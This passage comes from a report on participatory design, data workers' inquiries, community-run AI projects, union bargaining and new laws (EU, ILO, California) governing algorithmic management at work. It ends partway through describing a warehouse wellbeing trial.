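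The effects on the participants are clearer. All said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in the charity. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but found that many gave as much weight to need. One volunteer, though, trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. The researchers did not measure whether the dispatchers' workload or stress fell, although reducing that workload was one of the charity's two aims.

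### The people a service is for

None of the participants were clients who depended on the donated food. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients usually didn't know where the food came from, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at pantries and shelters spoke for them instead. Staff can reasonably do this on some questions, but a pantry manager may want large, predictable deliveries while a client wants food she can cook without an oven. All but one of the participants were white, and most of those who reported their education had a degree.

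The time commitment probably also affected who had a say. Participants received $10 an hour for four or five sessions, and eight dropped out of the later ones because their jobs or schedules changed. The algorithm kept the models these eight people had built early on, but they couldn't revise them. The researchers planned to recruit clients and more people from minorities for the next version.

Voting has limits even when clients take part. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that methods based on individual preferences can hold back social justice. Whoever writes the list of options decides much of the outcome before anyone votes. For example, a client who compares two pantries can't tell the program that she would rather have a supermarket on her street.

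A vote can also let a majority win every time. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a public budgeting method that addresses this by giving each voter an equal share of the money to spend on projects. If 100 residents share $100,000, 30 who want wheelchair ramps can spend up to $30,000 on them, even if the other 70 would prefer a fountain. Before the algorithm runs, a citizens' committee decides which values should guide the spending. Afterwards, each participant gets a receipt showing how their share was spent.

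In social services, the staff who use a system and the people they serve may want different things from it. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin are working with homelessness caseworkers, who have to record information about clients for financial and performance reports. The caseworkers see this as a burden that doesn't help them serve clients. The researchers are exploring whether language models could make the records useful in caseworkers' conversations with clients. They want tools that add to caseworkers' skills rather than replace them.

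Software that turns a conversation into complete notes could make a caseworker's job less tedious and more meaningful, but a client might prefer that his drug use never enter the record. A team that designed only with caseworkers could easily miss that preference.

The Pittsburgh study offers some evidence of such differences. The charity's staff gave travel time and the date of the last donation much more weight than anything else, while donors, volunteers and recipient organisations spread their weights more evenly. One staff member favoured poor areas when she wrote general rules, but gave more weight to travel time when she compared individual cases, because she was thinking about the day's practical problems. She chose the model based on her comparisons. Staff under pressure may therefore design a system that makes their own day easier, even when they share their clients' goals.

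### Data workers as paid researchers

Data workers label the examples that AI systems learn from and remove disturbing posts from social media. Although they are workers, they face many of the same obstacles as a community without an employer. Many work for contractors or online platforms in different countries from the technology companies that need their work, and confidentiality agreements discourage them from speaking out. AFP (2025) reports that most people who refine data for AI have jobs that can end overnight.

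In the Data Workers' Inquiry, 25 data workers from ten countries investigated their own jobs between 2023 and 2025. Miceli, Dinika and colleagues organised the project and describe its method in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. Each worker, or group of workers, chose a question, interviewed or surveyed colleagues, and decided how to present the results. The organisers trained them in research methods and gave each project a budget. They paid each participant €35 an hour, the wage of a junior researcher in Germany, for 50 to 70 hours of work. The workers owned what they produced, which included reports, comics, podcasts and films.

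Several inquiries describe serious harm to workers' mental health. Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated content for Meta in Nairobi for two years through the contractor Sama. *Content Moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) reports that moderators there suffered psychological trauma and that some coped through drug abuse or self-harm. FES's *Data Workers' Inquiry* adds that workers who watched graphic violence every day lacked adequate mental health support.

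Others focus on pay and control. Alexis Chávez reports that Amazon Mechanical Turk pays some workers in gift cards instead of money, which makes them more dependent on the site, especially in unstable economies. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, made an animated film about low pay, irregular hours and unpaid time on data platforms. An inquiry into TikTok moderation on the Data Workers' Inquiry website describes constant performance metrics and competition between colleagues, much like algorithmic management in warehouses.

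The companies dispute parts of this account. According to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*, Meta says it audits its contractors, who are responsible for daily working conditions, and Sama calls many of the allegations inaccurate or misleading. Scale AI, which also hires data workers, told AFP that it pays at least the local minimum wage, offers an anonymous support hotline and lets workers stop a disturbing task. Being able to stop helps workers much less if they lose pay for doing so.

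The inquiries can't establish how common these problems are. The organisers accepted only people already involved in organising data workers, who had more reason than most to look for grievances, and there was no comparison group. But a moderator may tell a colleague things she wouldn't tell her employer or a visiting academic. The findings also agree with a separate investigation, Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), which drew on interviews with 113 data workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines and reported psychological and economic harm.

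Some inquiries led to practical help. Botlhokwa Ranta, who was studying the treatment of migrant women at Sama, learned that dismissed colleagues were stranded in Nairobi with debts and expiring visas. Ranta and the organisers set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get passports and travel home. Three Meta moderators in Germany turned the demands in their podcast into a letter, which one of the organisers read at a hearing in the European Parliament. Fuentes Anaya also testified there. Miceli and colleagues do not report any company raising pay or improving counselling as a result.

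Gebrekidan and the psychologist Kauna Malgwi, both former moderators, went on to work with Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) on *Beyond Content Exposure*, a study of the systemic causes of African moderators' mental health problems. With support from a British union, Gebrekidan then interviewed TikTok workers in London for *Unveiling* (2026, published under the name Fasica Berhane). *Unveiling* reports similar psychological strain and a lack of mental health support.

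### The costs of speaking for others

Being a researcher could harm a worker's wellbeing. Ranta found it traumatic to revisit colleagues' accounts of sexual violence, and the organisers brought in a therapist for her and the other researchers. The moderators in Germany risked retaliation because they named Meta and their employer, Telus Digital, despite strict confidentiality agreements. They used false names, distorted their voices and spoke German so that nobody would recognise their accents in English. Their established trade union gave them no legal protection.

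Workers elsewhere also risk retaliation. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports that content moderators in Turkey accused a TikTok contractor of firing them for trying to unionise. A good hourly rate doesn't make up for losing a job, so a fair project also needs lawyers and a way for people to stay anonymous.

Data workers also disagree about who they are. Some moderators in Kenya called themselves tech workers, while moderators in Germany preferred "data workers". People who labelled data on gig platforms thought moderators had better protection than they did themselves. One of the inquiry's researchers supported free-market policies, although the project is rooted in Marxism. Miceli and colleagues leave open whether such a project should make room for views that conflict with its politics. Excluding those views would limit participation mainly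 to workers who already share the project's politics.

### When data workers stopped a project

In *When Workers Want to Say No*, DiSalvo, Rothschild and colleagues (2024) describe what happened when data workers could refuse a task without losing pay. The researchers run DataWorks, a small business at the Georgia Institute of Technology that cleans and labels data. It hires adults from groups with little access to computing careers, trains them, and pays salaries with health insurance. Over three and a half months, its staff attended weekly workshops on machine learning and on how data can harm people.

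A few months later, a researcher from another institution asked them to judge whether short statements were examples of African American Vernacular English. Some statements came from social media, and an algorithm had generated others. The client hoped to improve the algorithm and chose DataWorks because its workers, all Black at the time, knew the language.

The workers soon objected because many statements were sexual, homophobic or racist. They also said they knew only a Southern dialect and couldn't judge how Black people spoke in Chicago or Los Angeles. They worried most about how others might use the finished system, and asked, "Who really wants to be able to identify Black speakers?" They stopped work and asked to meet the client.

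The first meeting went badly, but the client later agreed to filter out profanity, let workers mark statements as "concerning" and give them space to explain why. The workers finished the first batch. Several months later, a second batch arrived with more offensive material, and they stopped again. This time the client's lead researcher came to answer their questions and agreed to a stricter filter. The workers also wrote an agreement on what the client could do with the data, and they finished the job only after the lead researcher signed it.

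The DataWorks staff received their normal wages throughout both stoppages. By contrast, a gig worker who turns down a task may earn nothing, and the platform can offer it to someone else. The DataWorks staff influenced how they did the job and set conditions for whether it went ahead. They have since declined several similar projects. DataWorks also began to choose its managers from among the workers, starting with one who had led the resistance.

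DataWorks was an unusually favourable workplace. It had hired only 13 people by the time of the study, had money in reserve and had an academic client willing to listen. Even so, the stoppages disrupted its schedule and threatened its finances. The agreement on using the data would also be very hard to enforce. Greater awareness was not always good for the workers' wellbeing, at least at first. One worker left a workshop in tears after a video about data and racism, and DiSalvo and colleagues admit they had not considered how stressful such material could be. They have since revised the material.

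### Communities that run their own AI

Some communities have started their own projects without waiting for a university or company to invite them. Masakhane is an online network for African languages, many of which have too little digital text for ordinary translation systems. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 400 people from over 20 countries had joined by 2022. Anyone could take part, and members voted on meeting agendas and moved between collecting text, checking translations and building models. One project produced 46 sets of reference results for machine translation, including translation from English into 39 African languages.

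This openness lets many people contribute, but it also lets companies benefit from their work. A large technology company can combine the freely shared data with far more computing power than Masakhane has, and sell a product that does little for speakers of African languages. Birhane and colleagues warn that the company could then become the accepted authority on those languages.

In ten days in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language for the Māori project Te Hiku, enough to build speech recognition and other tools. They refused to give the recordings to outside companies because they did not want people with no connection to the language to shape its future. They insisted that Māori people build any technology based on the data and benefit most from it. Progress may be slower without a large company's engineers. But a speech recogniser for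 one language can be useful without a worldwide market, so small scale is less of a weakness for the project than it would be for a company.

Communities may have options between sharing everything and keeping everything private. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes that different groups contribute separate models to a shared system, which could make it possible to trace what each group added. The groups could then vote on decisions with a Borda count, as in Pittsburgh. However, the researchers ran their test systems centrally and did not test collective control. They also suggest that votes could be weighted by how much each group contributes, which would reward effort but could leave a small language community with almost no say.

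Cooperatives already have rules for deciding who speaks for their members. In India, the Self-Employed Women's Association (SEWA) has a federation of cooperatives that women in informal work own and run. Sandusky (2024), writing for the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, describes how the federation worked with an international network on a free toolkit for applying cooperative principles to AI. The toolkit's main example so far involves simpler technology that two women's farming cooperatives used during the pandemic. They added WhatsApp to the local centres where members already exchanged information, which helped them cope with the disruption. AI that assigned work or set prices would be a harder test, because its decisions could benefit some members at the expense of others.

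## The case that participation needs bargaining power and law behind it

A hotel can ask its housekeepers to help redesign the app that assigns their rooms, then ignore their suggestions. Most employees can't vote out a manager who buys bad software, as members of a cooperative can. Many trade unionists and labour scholars therefore think design workshops change little unless workers can also refuse a system, or delay it until the employer agrees to changes. They want that power to come from collective bargaining, or from laws that apply whether or not an employer is sympathetic.

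This argument matters most where workers and managers want different things. Housekeepers and managers may both want an app for reporting missing linen quickly, and a workshop is a good way to design one. They are more likely to disagree about how many rooms a housekeeper should clean in a day. A workshop can make that disagreement clearer, but the manager still sets the number. The housekeepers who discussed mock-ups of UpKeep turned down a button for declining urgent rooms because they thought anyone who used it would risk her job.

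### What participants get to decide

Most of the numbers behind this argument come from Delgado and colleagues' review of 80 AI projects. All 80 aimed to improve the user's experience, but only eight involved participants in shaping the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 projects. In 68 projects, researchers asked people about their preferences or values, usually only once, through methods such as surveys, interviews or role-play. Three projects involved people from the community throughout, and none asked participants early on how they wanted to take part. In a call centre, this kind of participation might let agents decide how a warning about an angry caller is worded, but not whether the software should score their calls.

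To find out why, the researchers interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects in universities, companies, a non-profit and the public sector. Most said they wanted to share more power than they could. Company researchers had to fit participation around senior managers' targets, while academics needed to publish quickly and often had students for only one semester. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another had become "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

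Some teams saved time by using stand-ins for the people their system would affect. Delgado and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **People who know or resemble the group.** Teachers played the part of children in one project, and trained actors played patients in another. A technology company asked employees who had grown up in similar circumstances to its intended users.
- **Specialists in user research.** They talk to participants and report back to the engineers, who may never meet them. One interviewee from the technical side said, "I hardly got to talk to them at all."
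- **Models trained on people's choices.** The Pittsburgh food charity's algorithm worked this way. Such a model can go on voting for a person's old priorities after she has changed her mind.

Union representatives also speak for other people and can misjudge what their colleagues want. But members can question a representative and vote her out, whereas the children could not replace the teachers who spoke for them.

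Delgado and colleagues warn that participation can exploit participants, reinforce existing hierarchies or take the place of something more meaningful, and they reject the idea that any participation is better than none. For example, an employer that has held two workshops may refuse to negotiate with the union on the grounds that it has already consulted staff.

The review's figures are weaker evidence about workplaces than they seem. The review covers research papers, mainly from computing conferences, and many of the projects concerned education, health care or public services rather than the participants' own jobs. Unions that negotiate over software rarely write conference papers about it, so the review probably missed some cases where workers had the most power. It also doesn't treat full control by participants as the right goal for every project. It recommends deciding beforehand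 how much authority they will have, which would at least let workers know whether a workshop is worth their time.

### Participation as work, consultation and justice

People can also contribute to an AI system without having any say in it. *Participation Is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2022) counts this unpaid or badly paid help as participation, along with workshops and long partnerships. The table lists the paper's three forms of participation and its recommendations for each.

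| Form | Typical example | Influence over the system | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Labelling pictures, or correcting a system's mistakes while using it | Very little | Ask for consent, let people opt out and pay them |
| Consultation | A short workshop during a project | Some, if the designers listen | Plan the process for the particular place and people |
| Justice | A long partnership that deals with the causes of harm | A share in the aims, and ways to get harm put right | Make it genuine and lasting |

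The first form is common in offices. Suppose a company buys an AI assistant for its claims handlers, and the vendor uses the handlers' corrections to improve the product. Their knowledge makes the software more valuable and may eventually make their own jobs easier to automate. They have participated in its development without being asked. Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation washing" for presenting involvement as democratic when it mostly benefits the company.

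Consultation also loses value as a product spreads to new workplaces. A vendor might design a scheduling system carefully with the staff of one bakery chain, then sell it to hospitals, where nurses have very different needs. Repeating the consultation in every hospital would be expensive, and software companies make money by selling the same product many times at little extra cost. Sloane and colleagues add that concerns about intellectual property can prevent longer partnerships.

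They doubt that companies can offer participation as justice at all, given the pressure to make a profit. They argue from examples and don't measure how often participation is exploitative. The paper proposes a database of failed participation projects that others could learn from. Its recommendations on consent and pay are also voluntary, so a company could ignore them unless a contract or a law required otherwise. Unions think they can help put such requirements in place.

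### What happened to couriers

Food delivery is a good test of worker-centred design because researchers have studied couriers so much. In *Revisiting Worker-Centered Design* (Ma, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026), four researchers who have worked on the industry since 2021 examine their own field. They draw on their studies of couriers in Europe and China, interviews with designers at eight platforms in five countries, published research and news reports. They conclude that most projects stop at proposals, a few produce prototypes, and tools that reach workers, such as Turkopticon and Dynamo, are rare.

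Most proposals depend on a platform adopting them, and platform designers explained why this seldom happens. Companies could replace couriers who left because there were plenty of migrants in Europe and labour was cheap in China, so they had little reason to treat couriers better. Designers who cared about couriers felt unable to push for better treatment, especially when their own jobs were insecure. Turkopticon avoided this obstacle because workers could install it without the platform's agreement.

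Well-intentioned designs could also do harm. Ma and colleagues built a prototype for couriers to share good places to wait, such as shady trees and friendly restaurants. Many didn't want to reveal their spots to competitors. Others used it to mark "difficult customers" and "unfriendly neighborhoods", which could help other couriers but also stigmatise everyone living in those neighborhoods. Designers at the American company DoorDash saw its DashMart stores, which employed full-time couriers with benefits, as a way to make the work more secure. Later investigations found more managerial control and less flexibility.

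Helping couriers can affect other workers. During a price war between three Chinese platforms in 2025, discounts brought small restaurants several times their usual number of orders. Cooks and packers on hourly or fixed pay had far more to do without a matching rise in wages. Couriers, who had strict delivery deadlines, rushed the kitchen staff and complained about delays. When platforms eased the pressure on couriers, for instance by dropping fines for late deliveries, customers complained, particularly office workers with short lunch breaks. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that designers should consider the whole chain of workers instead of one group.

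The price war doesn't quite prove their point, because discounts, not concessions to couriers, overloaded the kitchens. Still, the risk is real and applies to bargaining too. A couriers' union could win longer delivery times without asking what suits the cooks, much as UTOPIA helped skilled graphic workers more than typists. An agreement that covered both groups would be more likely to deal with the conflict.

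Some improvements came without design or bargaining. When the online retailer JD entered Chinese food delivery in 2025, it offered welfare benefits to attract couriers, and its rivals had to follow. In Lisbon, so many couriers waited at fast-food restaurants that the restaurants gave them a table, then a corner, and eventually separate counters with order screens. A shopping centre and the city created motorcycle parking after couriers began leaving their bikes in rows by the trees. But couriers can't raise their rate per delivery by gathering at restaurants, and a company that offers benefits because it is short of workers may withdraw them when workers are plentiful.

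### What designers can give negotiators

Designers can reply that unions need the knowledge design projects produce in order to bargain well. A union that wins the right to negotiate over software still has to know what to ask for, and the Norwegian metalworkers at first had no settled goals for computers. UTOPIA would count as a failed proposal by the standard of Ma and colleagues, yet Swedish unions used its requirements in negotiations.

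In a more recent example, hotel housekeepers proposed that UpKeep stop supervisors from assigning more rooms than their union contract allows. A union negotiator who had never used the app might not have thought of this, and the women couldn't have used a workshop to make the hotel accept the limit.

Design research can also make legal rights more useful. Many new laws entitle workers to an explanation of an automated decision. But an explanation of one day's assignment would not have helped the restaurant worker who wanted to know why the same colleague was always at the bar. Lawmakers and unions can use interviews like his to work out which explanations to ask for.

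This reply works best where somebody is ready to use the results. UTOPIA's requirements reached strong unions that negotiated regularly with newspapers. Eight gig workers who suggest changes in a workshop have no comparable union, so their ideas may go no further than a research paper. Designers could find out at the start which union, council or regulator might use their work, and ask what that body needs to know.

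### How a German works council can hold up software

Works councils in Germany have unusually strong rights over technology that monitors workers. Under the country's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts interpret "designed" broadly, so it is enough that the equipment can do this, whatever the employer intends. A call centre that wanted software to score its agents' calls would go through these steps:

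1. The employer tells the works council about its plans early enough for the council's views to make a difference. Since 2021 the law has mentioned the use of AI explicitly.
2. The council studies the system. If it has to assess AI, it can bring in an expert, and the employer pays.
3. The two sides negotiate a works agreement. The council might accept scoring for coaching but insist that managers can't use scores in dismissals, and that the company deletes recordings after 30 days.
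4. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. If the employer starts using the software without an agreement or a decision, the council can ask a labour court to stop it.

This gives workers much more influence than a workshop does, but it isn't a complete veto, because the board can approve a system the council dislikes. In practice, the power to delay may matter as much as the power to refuse, because an employer that wants the software running by a certain date has a reason to offer better terms to avoid a delay.

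The right also covers monitoring better than it covers workload. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser. The employer couldn't see what staff did there, so the court held that the council's right over monitoring equipment did not apply. Works councils therefore have more control over algorithmic management than over an optional AI assistant that leads people to take on too much work, as happened at the company Ranganathan and Ye studied.

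Workers also need a works council that can negotiate with the company controlling their work. Employees have to elect the council, and most small German firms have none. Food couriers face a further obstacle when they work for subcontractors, a practice in German food delivery that Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) discuss in *Employees without Employers*. A council at a subcontractor could negotiate with that company, but the platform's app would still direct the couriers. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states in national lawmaking, has suggested requiring platforms to employ couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support the idea.

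### What American screenwriters won by striking

American unions have no equivalent of the works council, so they depend on contracts with employers. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, won some of the best-known clauses on AI after a strike of 148 days in 2023. Under the agreement:

- A studio can't require a writer to use AI software.
- A writer may choose to use it, but only if the studio consents.
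- A studio that gives a writer AI-generated material has to disclose this.
- AI output doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit.

The first two clauses keep AI closer to an assistant than a manager, since the writer decides whether to use it. The last also protects income and recognition. Without it, a studio could generate a poor first draft and pay a writer less to rewrite it than it would pay for an original script.

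The clauses do less to limit workload. If a writer chooses to use AI and finishes a script sooner, the clauses don't prevent the studio from expecting the next one sooner. They also didn't settle whether studios may train AI on writers' scripts, although the union reserved the right to argue that this was unlawful. Few workers have the writers' bargaining power. The writers' strike halted much of American television and film production, but if customer-service workers went on strike, their employer might be able to send the calls to another country.

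### Where the main laws stand

Laws can protect people who have no union and can't afford a long strike. Four recent sets of rules cover AI or automated decisions at work, though not all are in effect yet.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms in the EU | Explain automated systems, leave suspensions and dismissals to humans, consult representatives | Due in national law by 2 December; only four countries met the deadline |
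| EU AI Act | Workers whose employers use certain kinds of AI in the EU | Don't infer emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons; inform workers about high-risk AI and have people oversee it | Emotion ban in force since February 2025; high-risk duties originally due in August 2026, with a delay proposed |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | Platform workers in countries that ratify it | Disclose automated systems, explain harmful decisions and review the most serious ones | Adopted in June 2026; can't take effect before June 2027 |
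| California's SB 947 | Workers at public and private employers in the state | Don't rely solely on software to fire or discipline people; check and disclose its role | Signed on 30 September 2026; applies from July 2027 |

### Platform workers in Europe

Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. The Platform Work Directive presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. Employees usually have a right to the minimum wage and sick pay, but the European Commission estimates that one in five platform workers are wrongly classed as independent contractors.

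The directive also regulates algorithmic management, and these rules cover self-employed platform workers too. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge them, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss someone. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can also contest important decisions and ask for a human to review them. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems, and give workers a private channel to talk and organise. At Urban Company, where managers joined beauty workers' WhatsApp groups to identify protesters, such a channel might have helped workers organise safely.

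Simet and Bacciarelli, who write for Human Rights Watch, give some evidence that these rules address real problems. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had ever deactivated their account. Nearly half of those workers, or roughly one in seven of everyone surveyed, were later cleared of wrongdoing. In research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings. Human Rights Watch campaigns for stronger regulation, and people with a grievance may be more willing to answer its questions, but even a much lower rate of mistakes would affect many people.

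Most governments missed the deadline. On 1 December Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries that had adopted the necessary laws, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published drafts. Two days later Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reported that four had met the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists them as Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. Unions warn that some of the other countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that are late, as it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers, but such cases take years.

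Workers have some protection in the meantime. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system gave riders worse access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. Existing law can be powerful, but a ruling may come several years after a driver loses her account, and she needs money for rent before then.

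The directive covers only platforms, which leaves a large gap. A scanner may direct and time a picker in an ordinary warehouse as closely as any delivery app would, but the directive gives her none of these rights.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies to ordinary employers. Its clearest workplace rule bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data such as face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre therefore can't use software that judges from an agent's voice whether she is cheerful enough. The ban is less useful against software that marks her down for her callers' mood, because it protects workers and the callers are customers.

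The act also classes some AI as high-risk, including systems that select job applicants, monitor and evaluate workers, influence promotion or dismissal, or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. Employers using these systems must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee them and keep the systems' records. They must also inform affected workers and their representatives before they start using such a system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties until as late as December 2027.

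A duty to inform workers is much weaker than a duty to get their agreement. A German works council could use the information in negotiations, but employees without a council would know more about the system and still be unable to refuse it. The act's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. It probably wouldn't cover a basic timer that reports a worker after five minutes without a scan, although the timer would put the worker under just as much pressure as an AI system would.

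### A global standard for platforms

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions all vote, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The treaty covers pay, safety, employment status and algorithmic management, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). The *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to make platforms tell workers about automated systems before they start work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of a significant decision that harms their working arrangements or access to work. They can also ask for a review if a platform withholds their pay, suspends their account or dismisses them.

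The convention is less strict than the EU directive. It requires "appropriate human involvement" but doesn't say a person has to make the decision. A platform might let software suspend a driver on Friday and have someone review the case on Monday, after she has lost a weekend's income. Countries may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if covering them would cause serious practical problems, but they must consult employers and unions first.

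In other respects the convention goes beyond rules on algorithms. It covers the right to organise and bargain collectively, whether or not a worker counts as an employee. It also protects workers who leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their life or health in serious and imminent danger, which could help a driver who refuses an unsafe ride. But it binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after a second country ratifies it.

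### California's rules on firing by software

California has gone further than the rest of the United States. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that, according to HR Dive, would have required employers to tell workers in advance about automated decision systems. A year later he signed a new version, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. The California Federation of Labor Unions had sponsored bills in the package and declared victory (2026), so the law is partly a result of organised labour.

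Under SB 947, employers can't rely solely on software to fire or discipline someone. *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that when they rely on it "primarily", a human reviewer must support the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the worker's personnel file. The employer must then tell the worker in writing that it used AI, describe the data and name a person who can explain the decision. CDF Labor Law (2026), a firm that advises employers, notes that the law covers employers of any size and also applies to statistical software not marketed as AI.

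The reviewer could turn out to be a formality. Suppose a warehouse system flags a picker for a low rate, and a manager with 30 such cases confirms each one after glancing at the worker's file. If the picker's previous evaluations were also based on her scanning rate, the "other information" comes from the same source as the flag. The law will work better if reviewers have time to ask workers what happened and permission to overrule the software.

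Newsom signed several related laws at about the same time. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) describes bans on AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on using AI to monitor or predict workers' emotions, as well as a law that keeps licensed health workers in charge of clinical decisions. Annette Bernhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, called this "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said there was much more to do.

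Most of these rules don't limit the pace of work. They give workers information, reasons and a person to appeal to, all of which are resources in the job demands–resources model. An employer could obey every rule and still raise its targets. An older California law, in force since 2022, deals with pace more directly. Warehouse employers must tell workers their quotas in writing, and can't punish workers for missing a quota that would prevent them from taking legally required breaks or using the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed this and said it had no fixed quotas.

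### Employers' objections

Employers object that such rules are expensive, and for some they will be. The cost of human review depends mainly on how often a company disciplines people on the basis of software. If each review takes two hours, a retailer with 2,000 employees that disciplines 1 percent of them this way each year would spend 40 hours on reviews, or one person's working week. A platform with 100,000 couriers that suspends 5 percent of them a year would spend 10,000 hours, which is a full-time job for five or six people. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why platforms have more reason to resist human review than most other employers. If the Texas survey is even roughly right about mistakes, platforms also have a greater need for it.

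Notice requirements can be wasteful if they cover too much. When Newsom vetoed the earlier California bill, he objected in part that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. If employers had to announce every spreadsheet formula, workers would likely ignore the notices. SB 947 is narrower. It requires notice only after software has played a main part in disciplining or firing someone, so workers learn about the system too late to influence its design.

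A more serious objection is that bargaining causes delay. A vendor may update its software every few weeks, and an employer can't negotiate over every update. But the employer and workers can agree in advance on which changes matter, such as new uses of data or new penalties, and leave the rest to management. Delay can also be useful. At the Swedish locomotive repair shop, it gave workers time to develop another way to organise repairs.

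Companies also fear that they will have to reveal trade secrets. The ILO convention requires countries to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A suspended courier needs only the reasons for her suspension and the data behind them, not the source code. The conflict is harder to avoid when a union wants to know how an algorithm sets pay, since a rival could use the same information to poach workers. Confidentiality agreements and independent experts can help. But if a country accepts everything a platform calls commercially sensitive, the right to an explanation will give workers very little information.

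The broadest objection is that strict rules make companies less competitive or drive them away. Employers can point to Spain, where Deliveroo closed its business in November 2021, a few months after a law took effect that presumed delivery riders to be employees. The company said staying would require too much investment for an uncertain return. But it trailed its rivals there, so the law may not have been the main reason.

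Weak enforcement can also distort competition. A delivery company that pays the minimum wage and social insurance has higher costs than one that wrongly treats its riders as self-employed. The European Commission estimates that such misclassification costs public budgets up to €4 billion a year in lost taxes and contributions. A collective agreement with one company may leave it at a disadvantage, whereas a law that applies to every platform removes the cost advantage of misclassifying riders, so unions have a reason to want both.

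Platforms that have to treat couriers as employees may respond with fixed shifts and closer supervision, as reports on DashMart suggest. A courier could then gain sick pay but lose the freedom to choose her hours. The EU directive doesn't require fixed shifts, so a union could try to negotiate for both security and flexibility. A courier without a union would depend on what the company chose to offer.

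## Does a say in decisions improve workers' wellbeing?

Participatory design and collective bargaining both give workers a say in decisions about their jobs. Supporters usually expect this to be fairer and to make workers feel better. In one of the strongest trials, giving warehouse workers a say slightly reduced their distress for a few months and made them less likely to quit. But those workers were not designing AI, and earlier trials of participation at work found almost no benefit to mental health on average.

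### Committees in eight warehouses

Kelly, Siebach and colleagues (2024) describe how they set up the warehouse trial in *The Fulfillment Center Intervention Study*. They worked with an American retailer they call Sigma, which employed about 4,800 non-supervisory staff in 24 fulfilment centres, the warehouses that pack and ship online orders. Sigma used technology to track how many orders each worker filled and their "time off task", much as Amazon does. The researchers left out the only site with a union and seven others, mostly because their leadership had changed or they were too small or closing.

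That left 16 warehouses. The researchers first surveyed the workers, then grouped the sites by size and by whether they used conveyors, carts or robots. Within each group, they randomly chose which sites would set up a Health and Well-Being Committee. Eight sites did so, and eight carried on as usual.

Each committee was meant to have 10 to 14 volunteers from different departments, led jointly by a frontline worker and a supervisor. They met for an hour every two weeks in paid time and worked through a cycle:

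1. Collect complaints and ideas from colleagues, in conversation or through comment boxes.
2. Choose a problem and look for its cause.
3. Plan a solution and put it into practice.
4. Check the result and start again.

Members could raise anything from physical hazards to schedules or disrespectful treatment. In an article for MIT, Thielman quotes Erin Kelly, one of the lead researchers, describing a typical complaint that one part of a building had no broom, so workers who needed to sweep had to fetch one and then work faster to catch up. The committee got more brooms. Other committees let staff vote on the music or wrote illustrated guides for people sent to cover an unfamiliar department. At one site where new employees were struggling, the committee proposed giving each of them two more weeks of training and help from an experienced colleague.

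None of the changes Kelly describes altered the targets or the tracking. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving workers a say while they were still closely monitored. It can't show whether redesigning the monitoring software would benefit them.

### Less distress after six months, but not after a year

*Effectiveness of a Participatory Voice Intervention on Psychological Well-Being Among Warehouse Workers* (Siebach, Diaz-Linhart and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for mental health. Between 2021 and 2023, 2,813 workers answered at least one of three surveys. In the main questionnaire, workers rated how often in the past month they had felt nervous, hopeless, restless, worthless, so depressed that nothing could cheer them up, or that everything was an effort. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24. At the start, 51 percent of workers had moderate or severe distress.

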